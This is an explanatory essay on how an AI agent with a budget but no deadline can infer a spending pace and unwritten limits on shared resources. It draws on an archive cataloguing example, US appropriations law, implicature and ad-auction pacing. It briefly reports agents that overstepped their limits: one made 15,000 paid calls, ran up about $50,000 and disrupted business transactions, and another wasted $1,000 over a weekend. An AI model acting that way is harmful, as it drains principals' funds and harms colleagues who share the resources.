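# How an agent should infer unstated pacing and rate limits on shared resources

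## What a budget without a schedule leaves open

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, calling other software and paying for what it uses. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The budget is the total amount of a resource that the principal permits the agent to use, and the agent doesn't have to use all of it unless the principal says so. The horizon is the period the budget has to cover, and the pace is how much of the budget the agent uses per unit of time. A budget and a horizon together set a maximum average pace, but many principals give only the budget.

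Pace matters more when other people depend on the same resources. A shared resource is money, quota, machine capacity or human attention that others also draw on, and it often has a rate limit, which is a cap on requests or use per unit of time. Some providers post their rate limits and enforce them in software. Other limits are only expectations, such as the expectation in an office that nobody will occupy the printer all morning. An agent given only a goal and a sum of money has to infer both the pace and the unwritten limits. Its instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the right action depends on.

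OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, called for a written record of what an agent may do. The record has fields for the maximum cost and the latest time, and a shutdown timer stops the agent until somebody confirms a new record. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a price or a deadline for the bookings. The assistant proposes $4,000 and 24 hours, and asks whether that is right before booking anything. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its announcement of the October 2026 update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, stresses that models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

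Research on how agents spend often assumes a known schedule. *On Time, Within Budget* (2026) tests a planner for multi-step agent work under budgets of 5 cents, $1 and $20, with deadlines of up to 120 minutes. The planner simulates the remaining steps to decide how much money and time to spend now. *PORA* (2026) describes a controller that chooses before each action whether to allow an agent long or short reasoning, based partly on the remaining budget and the number of decisions left. An agent given only a budget lacks the deadline that the first method needs and the count of decisions that the second needs.

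### The archive

Suppose the director of an archive writes to an agent: "Keep our archive's catalogue up to date. You have $3,000 of model credit." The agent pays a provider 2 cents a page for a language model to read each scan and draft its catalogue entry. Processing the backlog of 200,000 pages would cost $4,000, which is more than the budget. Another 1,000 pages arrive each day and cost $20 to process. Six staff members also use the model, drawing on the same credit account and sharing the provider's rate limit with the agent. The scans sit on a file server that readers also use.

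A full year of what the director seems to want would cost $11,300, nearly four times the budget. Some pages will therefore go without an entry no matter how fast the agent works, and the agent has to decide which ones and when.

The credit is a stock, a resource that does not refill. The provider's requests per minute and the file server's capacity are refilling resources: their capacity returns with time. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for customers of its Claude models, keeps the two apart. Spend limits set the most an organisation may pay in a month, while rate limits cap requests and text per minute, and Anthropic replenishes that allowance continuously. (The monthly limit is a mixture, fixed within the month and full again on the first.)

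Who benefits when an agent holds back depends on whether the resource refills. Credit the agent leaves unspent today can still be used next week, by a colleague or by the agent itself. Request capacity that refills every minute is lost if nobody uses it, so holding back helps only people who want it at that moment. At three in the morning, with the staff asleep, nobody else may need it.

A posted rate limit is also a poor guide to pace. On the lowest of its three standard tiers, Anthropic allows an organisation to spend $500 a month and, on several models, to send 1,000 requests a minute. An agent in the archive's position, sending one page per request, could stay within that rate limit and still reach the monthly spending limit in 25 minutes if no other limit slowed it first. Anthropic would then pause use for the whole organisation, including the six colleagues, until the first of the next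 month.

### Four readings of $3,000

"You have $3,000" can mean that the agent must not exceed that sum, should spend it soon, must make it last for some period, or should save it for the most valuable work. In the figures below, "soon" means within one day, the period is 90 days, and the most valuable work is the one page in five that readers will ever consult, assuming the agent can tell which pages those are.

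| Reading | Backlog | New pages | The six staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling only | Anywhere from 0 to 150,000 pages done | Depends on the pace the agent picks | Cannot tell when the account will run dry |
| Use it soon | 150,000 done on the first day, 50,000 left | None done; they bring the total waiting back to 200,000 after 150 days | No credit from the second day, and a crowded rate limit on the first |
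| Spread it | 60,000 done, 140,000 left | All done for 90 days | The account falls by about $33 a day |
| Most valuable work | 40,000 done for $800, 160,000 left | 200 of each day's 1,000 done, for up to 550 days | Credit remains for months, and an urgent job of theirs can come before a dull page |

United States law on federal spending has a counterpart for each reading, which suggests that the ambiguity is older than AI agents. The simplest reading is that the budget is a ceiling. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, explains that an agency may not spend more than its apportionment, a binding plan that the president's budget office approves. But an apportionment also limits how and when the agency spends, so it includes something like a schedule, which the archive's ceiling lacks. It is also unclear whose limit the $3,000 is. It may be the agent's own allowance, or it may be what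 the account held when the director looked. In the second case, an agent that spends up to the limit has spent its colleagues' money too.

Using the money soon makes sense if the credit expires, or if the director wants results for an exhibition next month. Under section 1502 of title 31 (govinfo, 2013), a federal agency can use the balance of a time-limited fund only for expenses it properly incurred in that period, or to complete contracts it properly made. An official with such money left in the last month therefore has a reason to hurry. An agent has the same reason only if it knows of an expiry date.

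The closest rule on spreading money over time is section 1512, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 1512*. The president's budget office must apportion money for a definite period so that an agency doesn't spend at a rate that indicates it will need more before the period ends. Congress can require this because it has named the period, but the agent has to guess one, and its daily rate depends almost entirely on that guess. Over 30 days, $3,000 pays for 5,000 pages a day, which covers the new pages and cuts the backlog by 4,000. Over a year it pays for 411 pages a day, fewer than arrive. The section also lets officials divide money by activity or project instead of by month, which doesn't require a time period. The archive's agent might set aside $2,000 for the backlog and $1,000 for new pages, which would buy 100,000 old pages and 50 days of new ones.

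Where an appropriation has no definite period, the same section instead requires officials to apportion the money to achieve "the most effective and economical use". Taken literally, this describes the archive's budget, since the director named no period. The precedent slightly favours the fourth reading, but it does not settle the matter because agency officials know what counts as effective, while the agent has to work out from catalogue requests and old correspondence which pages anyone wants.

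### What "go slower" is supposed to achieve

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial-services company had set to reconcile its ledger. The agent met a corrupted value, its formatting tool failed, and it repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. Churchill credits the case to a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant.

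Anyone reading that story will want the agent to have gone slower, for three separate reasons: the budget might run out, the speed might harm others, and the principal might not be able to notice and correct a mistake in time. The ledger agent had all three problems at once, but in the archive they can easily occur separately.

Whether the budget lasts depends on how much the agent spends over the whole period, not on the time of day it spends it. If the agent handles only new pages, $3,000 lasts 150 days whether it processes each day's thousand pages in one minute or spreads them over the day.

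The hour matters to the people who share the rate limit and the file server. A thousand requests sent at ten in the morning could use up the whole minute's allowance and pull a thousand scans from the server while readers wait for theirs. The same burst at night might trouble nobody. Anthropic advises customers to start bulk jobs at a low rate and spread the requests evenly. It also lets an organisation cap each workspace, a separate area for a team or project. In its example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens (units of text) a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the rest. Without a cap, one workspace can use the whole limit, and an agent can infer little about its colleagues' needs from the fact that its requests are accepted.

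Spending from the credit account hurts colleagues in a different way. Their loss depends on the total spent, so spending slowly only postpones it. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tests language models on a small version of this situation, in which six problems share one paid budget and money spent on one is unavailable for the others. In the archive's case, staff can complain about the spending once they find out.

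A principal may decide to accept some harm of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 version changed the control of side effects from a rule no user could lift to one a user can explicitly override. The director could therefore tell the agent to press as hard as it likes, but a message that doesn't mention the staff doesn't give that permission.

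The chance to correct a mistake depends on how much the agent does between human checks. Suppose the agent enters the date the archive received each document instead of the date it was written. If it processes 1,000 pages a minute, an archivist who checks after an hour's lunch finds 60,000 wrong entries and $1,200 spent. With a limit of 5,000 pages a day and a check every morning, the mistake affects 5,000 entries and costs $100. Real principals check at irregular times. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, discovered the waste while out at dinner. Jenkins called the sum "pretty annoying" for one weekend.

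Budget controls do not reliably close this gap. InfoQ (2026), an outlet for software developers, recommends that teams set alerts on an agent's actions in the cloud, because these go off when the agent acts, whereas budget-based controls work only when the invoice comes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, likewise observe that people mostly measure an agent's cost after the run. They want agents to forecast their remaining budget at every step and to raise an alarm when they are unlikely to finish. PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §1512* notes that US officials must review apportionments at least four times a year. That interval may suit a government department, but it is too long for an agent that can spend a month's budget in a morning.

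These problems need different solutions, and solving one can make another worse. Working at night avoids disrupting readers, but it puts the fastest work in the hours when nobody is watching. A daily spending limit makes the credit last but still allows the ten o'clock burst. A trial batch of 200 pages costs $4, and an archivist who checks it before the agent continues may catch the date error without permanently slowing the work.

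### Jobs that end and duties that continue

If the director had asked only for the backlog, and the backlog had been 100,000 pages, the job would cost $2,000 at any speed, leaving $1,000 for the staff. If the agent finished this week instead of in three months, readers would have their catalogue sooner. When the budget covers a finite job, the agent doesn't have to pace its work to make the money last. It still has to consider the file server and mistakes, but once it has dealt with those, it can often finish early and should do so.

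The instruction to "keep up to date" has no end point. However fast the agent works today, it cannot catalogue pages that will arrive in March, but it can easily spend the money set aside for them. Cataloguing 1,000 backlog pages costs $20, the same as cataloguing one day of new ones. The whole budget covers three quarters of the backlog, 150 days of new pages, or a mix of the two. An agent that treats the director's message as a finite job will race through the old pages and then stop, and the catalogue will start to go out of date the next morning.

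The opposite mistake, working too slowly, is harder to notice because it doesn't lead to a shocking bill. All three worries are reasons to slow down, and an agent that catalogued nothing would never exhaust the account, delay a reader or enter a wrong date. The yearly pace of 411 pages a day is less extreme, but the catalogue would still fall 589 pages further behind every day while the agent looked prudent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats caution about side effects as something to balance against completing the task quickly and effectively, which makes slowness a drawback.

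*ZEBRA* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget among the phases of an agent's job. When a language model divided the budget, it gave two phases more than they could use. Those phases spent 40% and 55% of their shares while other phases ran short, and the paper calls this underspending "not restraint but waste". It compares the case to a student with 20 free hours who studies for only ten. The student earns more points per hour than a classmate who uses all 20, but ends up 20 points behind.

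The comparison only partly fits the archive. Nobody else can use the student's ten idle hours, but six colleagues can use any credit the agent leaves in the account, so unspent money is not necessarily wasted. The comparison fits the provider's request limit at three in the morning much better.

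## Reading the time frame from the instruction and its surroundings

The archive's director gave no time frame for the $3,000, but the wording of the message, the history of the account and the habits of the office all provide evidence of one. The agent can reasonably use this evidence to list a few plausible time frames, say a week, a month and a quarter, and give each a rough probability, though it is unlikely to be able to identify a single date.

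The agent has to look for this evidence, and agents don't always do so. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 language models 205 simulated tasks in which the user leaves out a requirement that an agent could discover by inspecting its surroundings. In one task, a user asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, when emergency contacts may still need to get through. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure partly reflects the selection of tasks, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model failed and another passed. It therefore doesn't estimate how often agents miss such requirements in an ordinary office.

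### Wording and units

Sometimes the units settle the time frame. "$3,000 a month" gives a pace, and "a month's credit" gives a horizon. A bare "$3,000" gives neither, so the agent has to look at the rest of the sentence. "Keep up to date" describes an ongoing duty, which counts against a horizon of a few days. With "clear the backlog", a horizon of a week would have been plausible. "To start with" would have suggested that the director meant to look again soon.

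The director's omissions are also evidence, though weaker than they first appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* sets out the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of how people mean more than they say. Grice held that speakers generally follow a Cooperative Principle, contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires. Under its four maxims, speakers should be truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear. Someone who answers "Are you going to Paul's party?" with "I have to work" has declined without saying so, and Grice called the unspoken part an implicature. For it to count as one, the listener must presume that the speaker is cooperating, the words must fit that presumption only if the speaker believes the unspoken part, and the speaker must expect the listener to be able to work this out.

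Grice defined implicature for statements, not for requests or silences. Swanson's *Omissive Implicature* (2016) extends the idea to silence. By not saying something, a speaker can convey that they lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. A cooperative director who needed the catalogue by Friday would have said so, so there is probably no Friday deadline.

The same reasoning also works against every other horizon. A director who wanted the money to last a month, a quarter or a year would have said so. Critics of Grice call this problem overgeneration. Listeners who hear "Some athletes smoke" infer that not all athletes do, because the speaker could have said "all". The speaker could also have said "several", but nobody infers that "Several athletes smoke" is false.

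Swanson answers that context decides which inference people draw. People who hear that prayer is permitted somewhere usually infer that it isn't required. But a patient who hears a nurse say "You can come in now" infers that coming in is required, because the nurse had reason to avoid the rudeness of an outright order. In the archive, the inference depends on how much reason the director had to mention each horizon. A Friday deadline would be unusual and harmful to miss, so the director had every reason to mention it. If the office has always run on monthly credit, the director had hardly any reason to mention the month. The director's silence is therefore evidence against unusual horizons, but very little evidence against the usual one.

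A principle from the linguist Laurence Horn leads to a similar conclusion. Speakers say no more than they must, and listeners fill in the ordinary case. If listeners are told that somebody stopped a machine, they assume she did it in the usual way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt Horn can predict when listeners will make this kind of assumption. "He broke a finger" suggests his own finger, while "He entered a house" suggests a house that isn't his. An agent needs some independent evidence of what is usual before it fills a gap this way.

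The agent should also allow for the possibility that the director has no time frame in mind. In an example of Grice's, a person planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France", which implies that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, someone who has never given an agent a budget may not know what schedule they want.

### The purpose of the task, and two legal defaults

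*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies economists' and lawyers' work on incomplete contracts to AI, comparing the objective a designer gives a machine with the contract an employer gives a worker. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything and drafting takes effort. Some gaps are deliberate because the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more. An agent should consider which kind of gap it faces. If a director never thought about timing, there is no hidden schedule to discover, but a director who planned to settle the timing later would expect an early report, before the money was spent.

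Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room and finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom add an implied term that penalises breaking it. This inference assumes that a community with rules exists, that both parties know those rules will fill gaps in the contract, and that the agent can predict what the community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can learn to read such rules, since writing the norms in beforehand seems to them as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

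They also separate this from learning an individual's preferences. In the archive's case, the agent would ask what the director's colleagues and other archivists would consider wrong, as well as what the director wants. They would probably consider it wrong to empty a shared account in an afternoon if every earlier credit had lasted for weeks. The purpose of the work can reverse that judgement. In one variation on the vase example, the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. Similarly, if a court needed the archive's records on Monday, the six staff might well forgive an empty account.

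Two American laws supply missing terms about time. Neither governs an email to an agent, but they show what a default has to contain. One is section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, and it applies to sales of goods. The New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination*, which is New York's text of the section, sets a reasonable time for delivery or "any other action under a contract" if the buyer and seller haven't agreed on one. The official comment, reprinted in the D.C. Code, bases "reasonable" on acceptable commercial conduct, given the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action. Under the comment, circumstances and usage can also imply a definite time even if nobody wrote one down.

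So the rule contains no number. A reasonable time for a crate of fish would be absurd for a ship. Another subsection is closer to the archive case because it covers contracts for repeated performances that have no stated end. Such a contract is valid for a reasonable time, and either party may end it sooner by giving reasonable notice. Likewise, the agent shouldn't treat "keep up to date" as a promise to work forever.

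The apportionment rule in Title 31, Section 1512 of the U.S. Code can produce a sustainable spending rate only because Congress has already fixed the period. Officials may divide the money by "operating seasons", which would suit an archive whose readers come mostly during term. Unless the official in charge specifies otherwise, money left over from one part of the period remains available in the next. Officials may also keep a reserve for contingencies and revise the division later.

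The sales rule is thus the better model for inferring the archive's missing time frame. Apportionment is useful only afterwards, for turning that time frame into a rate. One weakness of the sales rule is that courts apply it after the event, with evidence from both sides, while the agent has to apply it in advance, mostly with evidence from one side.

### The setting the director had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence about what its author wants rather than the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function, a rule that scores what a robot does, for a world she pictures as grass and dirt paths. She rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, and doesn't mention lava because she hasn't thought of it. A robot that follows her rule literally drives straight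 into lava when it meets it. The paper's robot infers that Alice would have written the same rule whether or not she minded lava, since either preference leads to the same behaviour in the world she pictured. It is therefore unsure about lava and, because it plans cautiously, goes round it.

The assumption underneath is that people tend to write objectives that would work well, judged by what they truly want, in the setting they have in mind. In symbols:

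P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here w̃ is the stated objective, w\* is the true one and M̃ is the setting the author pictured. V is the expected value, measured by w\*, of a robot following w̃ in M̃, and β measures how good the author is at choosing objectives. The robot then infers w\* from w̃ by multiplying this probability, for each candidate w\*, by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. To do that, it has to know M̃, and the true objective has to be among its candidates.

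The director of the archive probably pictured the office as it was before the agent came, when its six people couldn't have spent $3,000 in a day. At their pace, "use it as fast as you can" and "make it last a month" might have led to nearly the same spending, so the director didn't need to choose between them. But at 1,000 pages a minute, the agent could use up the credit in two and a half hours. The director's words are poor evidence about a speed the director never imagined, so a cautious agent would stay near the old pace until it learned more.

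This argument is only as reliable as the agent's guess about M̃. A director who has used agents before may have pictured such a burst and been happy with it, and the message would look the same.

### Earlier spending and top-ups

People had been looking after the account and the catalogue before the agent arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds a method on this observation. In its example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it, and nobody has told it not to break the vase. The robot knows that Alice has been living there for some time. For each thing Alice might care about, it works out how she would have acted and how likely the room would then be to look as it does now. An intact vase in the middle of a room Alice uses suggests that she wants to keep it whole.

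The method looks for the preferences θ that maximise p(s₀ | θ), the probability of the present state s₀, summed over every course of action that could have led to it. It assumes that Alice usually picks the better of two actions and nearly always does so when the difference is large. It also assumes that the robot knows how the environment works and which of its features might matter, an assumption Shah and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The robot needs a value for T, the number of steps over which Alice has been acting.

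The archive's credit balance is like the vase. If six people have drawn on the account every day for two years and it has never run out, somebody has been taking care of it, perhaps the director by topping it up or the staff by limiting their use. An agent that spent the whole balance this afternoon would use up what others had preserved.

The backlog is harder to interpret. In another of the experiments, Alice has put two apples in a basket, and the robot correctly infers that she would like more. But if the robot assumes that she had 100 steps to do this, it concludes that she can't have cared much about apples. By the same logic, 200,000 uncatalogued pages would suggest that the director doesn't care about cataloguing. But *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up to that work, points out that Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it. The director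 was probably busy too, having just paid for an agent.

Shah and colleagues tested the robot with wrong values of T. If T is too small, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could serve many purposes. If T is too large, it still learns correctly what to avoid but gets worse at inferring what to pursue. If this carries over from their small grid worlds to an office, the account's history is more reliable evidence that the agent should avoid emptying the account than of how much of the backlog the director wants done.

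There is also a vase that the method fails to protect. It stands far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival is no evidence of her wishes, and the robot knocks it over. The archive's staff have likewise never come near spending $3,000 in a morning, so the lack of past complaints about such spending isn't permission for it.

### Billing periods and signs of urgency

The archive's own calendar is better evidence of the time frame the director intends than the provider's monthly billing cycle. For example, a finance officer might report to the trustees every quarter, or a donor's grant might have to be spent by the end of March. The date when the provider resets its spending limit is easy to find, but it is weak evidence of what this director intends because the provider chose it for all its customers.

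Unlike the rest of this evidence, an expiry date sets an upper limit. If the credit lapses after 60 days, the agent can rule out a full quarter as the time frame. But the date doesn't show that the director wants the credit to last all 60 days.

Signs of urgency need similar care, because they often apply to only part of the work. Suppose a reader needs one family's letters by Thursday, and cataloguing those 800 pages costs $16. The agent should do them first, but it has learned almost nothing about how quickly to spend the other $2,984. An exhibition of the whole collection next month would be different, because it would set a deadline for most of the budget. An old email with "urgent" in the subject line may refer to work that someone finished weeks ago.

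### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. The agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each horizon before considering a given fact. For each horizon, it then estimates the likelihood, which is how probable that fact would be if that horizon were the true one. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

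Suppose the wording and the purpose leave the agent unsure of the time frame, so it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a week, 0.4 to a month and 0.3 to a quarter. It then finds in the account records that earlier credits lasted about a month each. It judges that the probability of such a history is 0.7 if the director plans by the month, 0.2 if by the quarter and 0.1 if by the week.

| Horizon | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Average pace for $3,000 |
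|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | $429 a day |
| A month | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.76 | $100 a day |
| A quarter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $33 a day |

The products add up to 0.37, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. The month was mildly favoured before and is now strongly favoured. There is still about a one-in-six chance that the credit has to last three times as long, and the agent should account for that chance when it chooses a pace.

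The likelihoods are judgements, so the agent should check how much the result depends on them. If it had put 0.5 on the month and 0.4 on the quarter, the posterior would be 0.09, 0.57 and 0.34. The month would still be most probable, but the probability of the quarter would have doubled.

Counting the same fact twice causes a larger error. Suppose the agent next notices that the provider bills monthly and applies the same three likelihoods again, which raises the probability of a monthly time frame to 0.93. But perhaps the director tops up the account monthly only because the bill arrives monthly, in which case the billing date adds almost no new information. Before multiplying again, the agent has to check whether the new fact would have been just as likely given the old one.

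### When the history misleads

The likelihoods in the table assume that somebody intended earlier credits to last a month. Perhaps they lasted that long because six people couldn't use them up any faster, and the director bought more whenever the balance got low. In that case, a credit would have been equally likely to last a month under any plan, so the history shouldn't change the agent's estimate, and the posterior goes back to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

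Usually the agent won't know which explanation is right. Suppose it considers them equally likely, and thinks that if staff speed alone set the pace, the credits would have lasted about a month with probability 0.5, whatever the director intended. Averaging that with the original likelihoods gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.35. The posterior probabilities become 0.21, 0.55 and 0.24, so a month is still the most likely time frame, but the probability that it is wrong is 0.45.

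The records may help to tell the two apart. The office was probably following a plan if it topped up the account on the first of every month regardless of the balance, whereas irregular top-ups, each made when the balance was nearly zero, suggest that the timing depended on how fast the staff used the credit. Records from a summer when half the office was away are especially useful, because a credit that lasted seven weeks instead of four would show that the pace depended on the number of people at work.

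The history can also be accurate but reflect a different task. Suppose the earlier credits were $600 each. At 2 cents a page, $600 pays for exactly 30 days of new pages, so the staff were keeping up with arrivals and leaving the backlog alone. The new credit is five times as large. If the old duration carries over, the agent should spend $100 a day for a month. If the old rate carries over, it should spend $20 a day for 150 days. The table left out the 150-day horizon, which gave it a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence could raise its probability.

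The director may instead have wanted a one-off push, perhaps with a deadline, since the extra $2,400 would pay for 120,000 backlog pages. The phrase "keep up to date" counts against this. If the agent thinks a push is 60% likely, and that in a push the probabilities would be 0.6 for a week, 0.3 for a month and 0.1 for a quarter, then combining these with the table's posterior for the other 40% gives about 0.39 for a week, 0.48 for a month and 0.12 for a quarter. The week, which the account history had nearly ruled out, is now almost as likely as the month.

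The agent should find out why the director bought a larger credit. It could check the purchase request or the minutes of a budget meeting, or ask the director a short question. More balances from the old account would not help, because they date from a time when nobody was trying to clear the backlog.

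## Spreading a budget over a known period: the method of ad auctions

Suppose the archive's agent has concluded that its $3,000 is most likely meant to last a month. That averages $100 a day, but the agent still has to decide which pages to pay for on Monday, and how to adjust on Tuesday if Monday cost $130. Advertising platforms have well-developed methods for both decisions. An advertiser sets a daily or monthly budget, and the platform's software decides, often thousands of times a day, how much to bid for the next chance to show an ad. The industry calls this budget pacing.

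When somebody opens a web page, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser with unlimited money should bid what the ad is worth to it, because a lower bid would never reduce the price and might lose an auction worth winning.

### Why greedy bidding runs out early

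A limited budget changes that advice. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) describes a bidder who has $10 and values each ad at $5. If the bidder bids $5 every time, they win the first six auctions and run out of money. If they bid $2, they lose the expensive auctions but still have money for cheaper ones later, and win seven. Both approaches cost $10, but the lower bid wins ads worth $35 instead of $30.

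Later ads can be better as well as cheaper. A restaurant that spends its whole budget by noon can't advertise to people choosing dinner. In *Smart Fast Finish*, Garg, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated one high-spending campaign on the delivery platform DoorDash and found that, without pacing, it could reach its daily spending goal within the first few hours. Greedy bidders also all start the day with full budgets, so they compete hard with each other in the morning and leave few bidders for the later auctions.

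### Throttling and lower bids

Platforms slow spending in two main ways. One is throttling, in which the software skips some auctions at random. It enters the advertiser in each auction with a probability set so that the budget lasts until the end of the period. The other is to enter every auction with a lower bid, usually by multiplying all the advertiser's bids by the same fraction. *Mystique* (2024), which describes the system Yahoo uses to pace more than a billion dollars a year, calls the first method hard throttling and the second, which Yahoo uses, soft throttling.

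The choice between throttling and lowering bids affects both the price of an ad and who sees it. Suppose 100 ads come up for auction in a day, each worth $2 to an advertiser with a $25 budget. Half would cost 50 cents and half $1.50, so winning them all would cost $100. If the software throttles by entering one auction in four, the advertiser wins about 25 ads at an average price of $1. If it bids $1 in every auction, the advertiser wins all 50 of the cheaper ads for the same $25. But the lower bids never reach the people whom rivals want most, while throttling reaches a random sample of everyone.

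Conitzer and colleagues prove that if rivals' bids stay fixed, an advertiser can do no better than multiply all its own bids by one well-chosen fraction. The proof assumes that a bidder who ties for an ad can choose what share of it to take. *Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2021) cites earlier research showing that throttling has desirable incentive properties, meaning roughly that advertisers gain little by misstating what an ad is worth to them.

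The archive's agent can't bid, because it pays a fixed price per page, but it can imitate either method. Suppose 1,000 new pages arrive each day, readers will only ever consult 200 of them, and the agent's daily budget of $4 is just enough to catalogue 200. If the agent throttles, it picks 200 pages at random, and about 40 of them will be pages that readers want. If it instead raises the minimum value a page must have, which is its equivalent of lowering a bid, it could catalogue all 200 wanted pages. But if it has no idea which pages those are, choosing by value is no better than choosing at random.

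### The shadow-price rule

Setting the right bid or the right threshold requires a way to compare an ad available now with ads that haven't appeared yet. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, derive one. Let the ad at auction t be worth v to the advertiser, and let d be the highest competing bid, which is also the price if the advertiser wins. Let y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An advertiser who knew every auction in advance would choose the wins that maximise

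Σ (v − d) · y, subject to Σ d · y ≤ B

where B is the budget. The budget makes this hard, because every purchase affects what the advertiser can afford later. The standard technique is to remove the budget limit and instead charge an extra amount m for each dollar spent. This m is the shadow price, the value given up elsewhere when one more dollar goes on the present ad. Each auction then becomes a separate decision, and the advertiser wants to win whenever

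v − d − m · d ≥ 0, which is the same as d ≤ v / (1 + m)

The advertiser doesn't need to know the price d before bidding, because in a second-price auction a bid of v / (1 + m) wins exactly the auctions where d is at or below that amount.

The remaining problem is to find m. If it is too low, the advertiser overspends, and if it is too high, money goes unused. The right value depends on auctions that haven't happened, so the software starts with a guess and corrects it. Let r be the target spend per period and z the actual spend. After each period, the software sets

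m to max(0, m + step × (z − r))

The formula comes from an upper bound on what any bidder could achieve. For every m, the best total profit after paying the extra charge, plus m times the budget, is at least the best result possible in hindsight. The most useful m makes this bound as low as possible. One period's contribution to the bound changes with m at the rate r − z, so adding step × (z − r) moves m in the direction that lowers that contribution. The floor at zero keeps the software from treating spending as a benefit in itself.

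For example, an advertiser has a budget of $240 for 24 hours, so r is $10 an hour. The shadow price starts at 0.50 and the step is 0.02. In the first hour the advertiser spends $16, which is $6 too much. The shadow price rises to 0.50 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.62, and the bid on an ad worth $1 falls from 67 to 62 cents. A dollar spent now has to bring in at least $1.62 of value. The table continues the example with invented spending for the next three hours.

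| Hour | Shadow price at start | Bid on a $1 ad | Spent | New shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 67 cents | $16 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 62 cents | $13 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 60 cents | $9 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 60 cents | $10 | 0.66 |

The shadow price tracks cumulative overspending. It has risen by 0.16, and dividing that by the step gives $8, the amount by which the advertiser is over target after four hours. The rule doesn't correct for this $8, so if spending continued at $10 an hour, the money would run out 48 minutes early. An agent could avoid this by recalculating r from the remaining budget and time, which here gives $192 over 20 hours, or $9.60 an hour.

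Platforms also stop bidding once the budget is spent, so the simulations in *Joint Feedback Loop for Spend and Return-On-Spend Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) include that hard stop. The paper describes shadow-price algorithms as the main method of budget pacing. It also studies campaigns with two limits, a budget and a minimum return on each dollar. When one program set a bid to meet the return target and a second then lowered it to stay within the budget, the results were poor and could be unstable. When each program proposed a bid and the platform used the lower one, the results came close to those of a single program handling both limits. An agent with both a budget and a rate limit might reasonably do the same and follow whichever currently allows less.

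### Money left over and the size of the step

The "1 +" in the formula reflects an assumption that the advertiser values unspent money. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and other Google researchers, distinguishes this advertiser from one who wants as much value as possible from the budget and doesn't care about savings. The second advertiser bids v / m. The two bids differ most when the budget is ample and m is close to zero, because the second advertiser will then pay almost any price, while the first never bids more than an ad is worth.

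The archive is closer to the first case, because six colleagues can use whatever credit the agent leaves. With a shadow price of 0.50, the agent should pay 2 cents for a page only if the page is worth at least 3 cents. Even with more credit than it could use, the agent should skip a page worth only 1 cent. To apply this rule, the agent would need to express the value of a page in money, and nobody at the archive has done that.

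The step determines how strongly the software reacts. In the example, suppose the advertiser wins hardly anything once the shadow price reaches 2, because few ads sell for less than a third of their value. Total overspending then can't go much beyond $75, the amount that raises the shadow price from 0.50 to 2. With a step of 0.10, it couldn't go much beyond $15, but the bid would change more after every busy or quiet hour.

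Experiments at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, show how hard it is to correct spending by the right amount. In *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025) varied how strongly the company's software adjusted bids for small advertisers. A version that corrected large errors with large steps kept overshooting, and the average gap between planned and actual spending grew by 88% compared with the existing system. Averaging recent spending before reacting increased the gap by 173%, because the corrections came too late. A heavily damped version reduced the gap by 13% and the volatility of the bid multiplier by 54%. However, damping made the software slower to respond, and in one damped setting it took nearly half a day to reach a steady rate.

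### Following traffic instead of the clock

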